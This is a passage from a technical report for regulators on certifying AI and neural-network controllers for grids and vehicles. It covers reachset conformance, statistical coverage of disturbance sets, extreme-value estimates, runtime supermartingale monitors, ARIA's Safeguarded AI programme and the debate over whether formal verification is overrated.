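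*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) adds a condition that an assessor can easily check. The safety proof must calculate the range of possible outputs at least as cautiously as the conformance test did. The paper also acknowledges that engineers can check conformance on a finite set of recordings but cannot prove it in general.

Lützow and colleagues bound the remaining uncertainty statistically. If the method fits d widths to n independent recordings, the average probability that it covers a new recording is at least 1 − d/(n + 1). For a pendulum with five widths, 500 recordings are enough for 95% coverage, with less than one chance in a million that unrepresentative recordings make the true coverage lower. Coverage of 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. In 2,400 repetitions on simulated pendulums that were 5% longer than the model assumed, coverage fell below a limit set at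 99% confidence five times, and up to 24 would have been acceptable.

Each recording in the pendulum experiments had ten steps of 0.05 seconds, so it lasted half a second. At that length, 95% coverage allows a violation every ten seconds of operation on average, and 98% coverage allows one every 25 seconds. Both rates are far too high for a safety case that treats the disturbance set as a strict limit.

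The guarantee also requires recordings made under the conditions in which the controller will run. If engineers choose test manoeuvres to push the plant hard, the guarantee covers those manoeuvres and not ordinary service. It also applies to measured values rather than true ones. In a test with an industrial robot, Lützow and colleagues smoothed the signals first, so the guarantee covers only the smoothed signals. An assessor should check that smoothing has not removed short peaks that the proof must account for.

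Covering future conditions is harder still when there are few recordings. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) builds a disturbance set for small test vessels from the highest and lowest observed values. Even if conditions stay the same, a new independent reading has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of n earlier ones, or one in ten after 19 readings.

Because several companies hold the data, no designer can carry out all of these tests alone. Each owner could instead supply a conformant model of its own equipment. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow et al., 2026) reports results in which such models combine into a conformant model of the whole system. For a grid, the plant owners would have to include their real relay settings, which many of them got wrong in Spain.

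### What a clean record can show

Suppose a grid operator has recorded the largest disturbance of each day for ten years, and none exceeded the limit assumed in the proof. If each day has the same probability p of an exceedance, independently of other days, the probability of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. For ten years, or 3,650 days, the bound is about 0.0008. The record is therefore compatible with as many as one exceedance every three years or so.

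To show that disturbances exceed the assumed bound less than once in 1,000 years, the operator would need 3,000 years of data without an exceedance. A manufacturer that can pool data from 1,000 inverters reaches 3,000 inverter-years in three calendar years. But inverters with the same software can fail together, as they did near Odessa, and cars in the same storm all drive on wet roads. The number of independent trials may then be closer to the number of storms than to the number of cars.

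The same rule holds if the limit is the largest value in the record, because the designer fits only one number. Fitting more numbers weakens the result. Under Lützow and colleagues' formula, fitting five widths raises the bound on the probability of exceeding the limits from 3/n to about 9/n, so the operator needs three times as much data for the same assurance.

Extreme-value statistics try to go beyond the record by fitting a curve to the largest observations alone. This avoids one weakness of the bell curve that Zhu and colleagues assumed, whose shape depends mostly on ordinary days. One common version counts how often disturbances exceed a high threshold and fits the amounts by which they exceed it. If there are λ such events a year, the expected number a year that exceed the threshold by more than y is

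λ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes λe^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means that very large events are more common, and a negative one means that there is a maximum.

A hypothetical grid loses more than 1,000 megawatts twice a year, with σ = 300 megawatts. The table shows the loss it would exceed once a century on average.

| Shape ξ | Loss exceeded once in 100 years | Maximum possible loss |
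|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,980 MW | 2,500 MW |
| 0 | 2,590 MW | None |
| 0.2 | 3,830 MW | None |

Ten years of records would contain about 20 such events, so the standard error of ξ would be about 0.2. An assessor could not reliably distinguish between the three rows with this data, although the largest estimate is nearly twice the smallest. The assessor should therefore ask for the whole range of estimates, not just the best one.

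The extrapolation also assumes that the future resembles the past. The sudden loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand in the PJM region in 2026 was two and a half times the Northern Virginia loss of two years earlier, and new data centres are changing the tail of the distribution while engineers measure it. Where equipment ratings set a physical maximum, the designer can use that instead of a fitted curve. Tyre grip similarly limits how hard other drivers can brake. For waves and gusts, statistics may be the only option.

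### Monitoring the assumptions in service

Past records cannot guarantee that the disturbance assumptions will hold in the future, so a safety case can add a monitor that checks them while the system runs. For a bounded disturbance set, the monitor calculates the latest disturbance from the measured states. A single value outside the set, after allowing for sensor error, shows that the assumption has failed.

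A probabilistic assumption is harder to monitor, because an unlikely event does not show that its estimated probability was wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this case. A supermartingale certificate is the probabilistic counterpart of a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function. It is a function of the state whose average value must fall, or at least not rise, from one step to the next, although the value may rise on individual steps.

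The monitor treats each step as a bet against the certificate:

1. It starts with one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each step, it stakes a fraction λ of its money, based on what it has seen so far.
3. After the step, it gives the change in the certificate a score W, which is positive if the certificate did worse than its permitted average.
4. It multiplies its money by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

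If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the money grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the money reaching 1/δ units is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. With δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off at 20 units.

Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves towards a target but slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step −0.25. With a fixed stake of one half, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If a steeper slope makes the robot slip half the time, the money grows by about 10% per step and typically reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 32 steps. Ten slips in a row would also trigger the alarm.

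Real changes are usually subtler. Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the stake: weighting all past steps equally, giving more weight to recent steps, and giving more weight to steps that started from similar states. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm after the plant changed. Where at least half did, it also gives the median delay, measured in observations.

| Plant and change | Equal weights | Recent steps | Similar states |
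|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% of feedback lost | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% of feedback lost | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Giving more weight to similar states helped most when the certificate failed in only part of the state space. Across all 18 control settings, the weighted version raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 28% and 30% for the other two. On neural-network controllers with altered plants, it raised an alarm in 43% of runs when the only requirement was that the certificate not rise on average.

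The method limits false alarms, which could otherwise lead operators to switch the monitor off, but it limits missed violations less strictly. When the linear controller lost 5% of its feedback, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each version of the method missed the failure in more than half the runs. A regulator should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the assumptions hold. Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee detection of a violation that lasts long enough, but the time required grows with the inverse square of its size, so a violation half as large may take four times as long to detect.

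### When the alarm comes late

The grid-frequency model runs at 20 steps a second, so 732 observations take 37 seconds and 2,241 take nearly two minutes. In Spain, 22 seconds passed between the first large transformer trip and the loss of synchronism. Statistical monitors are therefore better suited to slow changes, such as a weakening actuator. For an aircraft encounter of 40 one-second steps, the monitor would probably have to carry its accumulated evidence from one encounter to the next, and an alarm would protect later flights.

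A monitor that checks each disturbance directly is much faster, but it detects a disturbance only after the disturbance has acted. In the scalar example, suppose the disturbance can grow by at most 0.05 per step. When it first passes 0.2, it is at most 0.25, and a guard with an allowance of 0.75 keeps the state within 1. The monitor then switches control to the surrogate, which tolerates disturbances up to 0.5. Each further step of delay lowers the safe allowance by 0.05. If the alarm takes six steps, the allowance falls to 0.5, and the guard gives the network no more room than the surrogate guarantees on its own.

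The monitor replaces part of the assumption about a disturbance's size with assumptions about rate of change and delay. This is worthwhile for disturbances that build up, such as a rising wind. It does not help against the initial impact of a sudden disturbance, such as the loss of a generator, for which the guard needs the full margin in advance.

The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. If its safety proof uses the same disturbance set as the guard's, an alarm means neither proof applies. Designers should therefore prove the fallback safe for a wider set of disturbances than the one the monitor checks. The proof should also cover failures of the model, such as loss of actuator power.

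If the state has already left the region from which the fallback can recover, the system has to limit the damage. A grid can shed load, and a car can brake as hard as possible to reduce impact speed. Afterwards, the operator can take the network out of service, fit a new disturbance set that includes the event, and repeat the proof. Giacobbe and colleagues leave using alarms for such guarding and repair to future work, so for probabilistic certificates the link between an alarm and a safe response is still missing.

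### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious attempt to combine proofs and monitoring is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general approach, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can audit. The world model includes what this report calls the plant model and the disturbance set.

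*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the idea to power grids. Experts, helped by AI, translate requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI system then produces a narrow controller and a proof that it satisfies them. A separate program checks the proof before the controller goes into service, and operators monitor whether grid conditions still match the model's assumptions.

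This division of labour would suit a regulator because the proof checker can be small and well tested, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

However, the programme has moved away from physical systems for now. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA stopped the selection for an £18 million specialised-AI project and put the money into modelling and proof tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also dropped a planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications, though the first-round projects will run to completion.

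As of early December 2026, the call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system. This will test the proof tools hard, but it will reveal much less about disturbance sets, because software doesn't face physical disturbances such as wind gusts or battery ageing.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its director Ammann keeps physical control as a later goal. The thesis describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify together, which is a Simplex architecture with a monitored model. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again before then. A regulator should not expect the programme to produce a certified grid controller by that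 date.

The thesis also raises a practical problem for regulators, who need good reason to believe that a proof they receive concerns the system actually in service. Ammann wants to adapt methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party confirm a statement without seeing the confidential data behind it. These could let a vendor show a regulator that a network passed verification without revealing its weights, but they would not establish that the disturbance set is right.

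### The dispute over verifying the model

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach moves the problem without solving it. The developer still has to convince others that the world model matches reality closely enough, and may do better to spend the time on threat modelling (listing what could go wrong and why). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a further difficulty for road vehicles in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. The car's model of its surroundings comes from a machine-learning perception system, and nobody can assure its accuracy from the standpoint of dependability engineering.

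Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model has to be sound but does not have to be precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature never reaches 50. If the model's predictions include everything that can happen, a proof that holds for all of them also holds for the real system. Ammann adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. A monitor and a backup controller provide protection if the model is wrong.

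Tabas and Zhang's load limits, which come from capacities, are sound in this way. Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for the approach in general, and is less hopeful about problems that depend on what individual people do. The cases here support that ranking, since an assessor can look up a load's rating but has no comparable figure for a pedestrian's behavior.

In the comments under Ammann's reply, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful. The critic also thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes there is a guarantee. The second point is weak because every guarantee of this kind is conditional, and a monitor checks whether the condition holds.

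The first point is stronger, because wide ranges protect only against unknown values of variables in the model. In Spain, a large allowance for lost megawatts would not have made up for leaving voltages out of the model. A monitor might have detected the mismatch, but perhaps only after the cascade had begun.

The discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* centers on a similar disagreement. A supporter of formal methods points out that every branch of engineering has mathematical models and design rules backed by extensive experiments. Another participant answers that these models are approximations for particular uses, and that engineers overbuild their systems to suppress effects they cannot model well. The surrogate's spare margin in the scalar example is this kind of overbuilding, and setting the guard at 0.8 removes that margin.

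Hatfield-Dodds recommends threat modelling instead of a proof, but it is also the best available way to find the variables that a proof omits. An assessor could require the designer to list every relay, sensor, neighbouring plant or road user left out of the model, and to give for each the reason for the omission and a measurement that would show if it was a mistake. Conformance tests cannot produce this list, because equipment that has never operated does not show up in the recordings.
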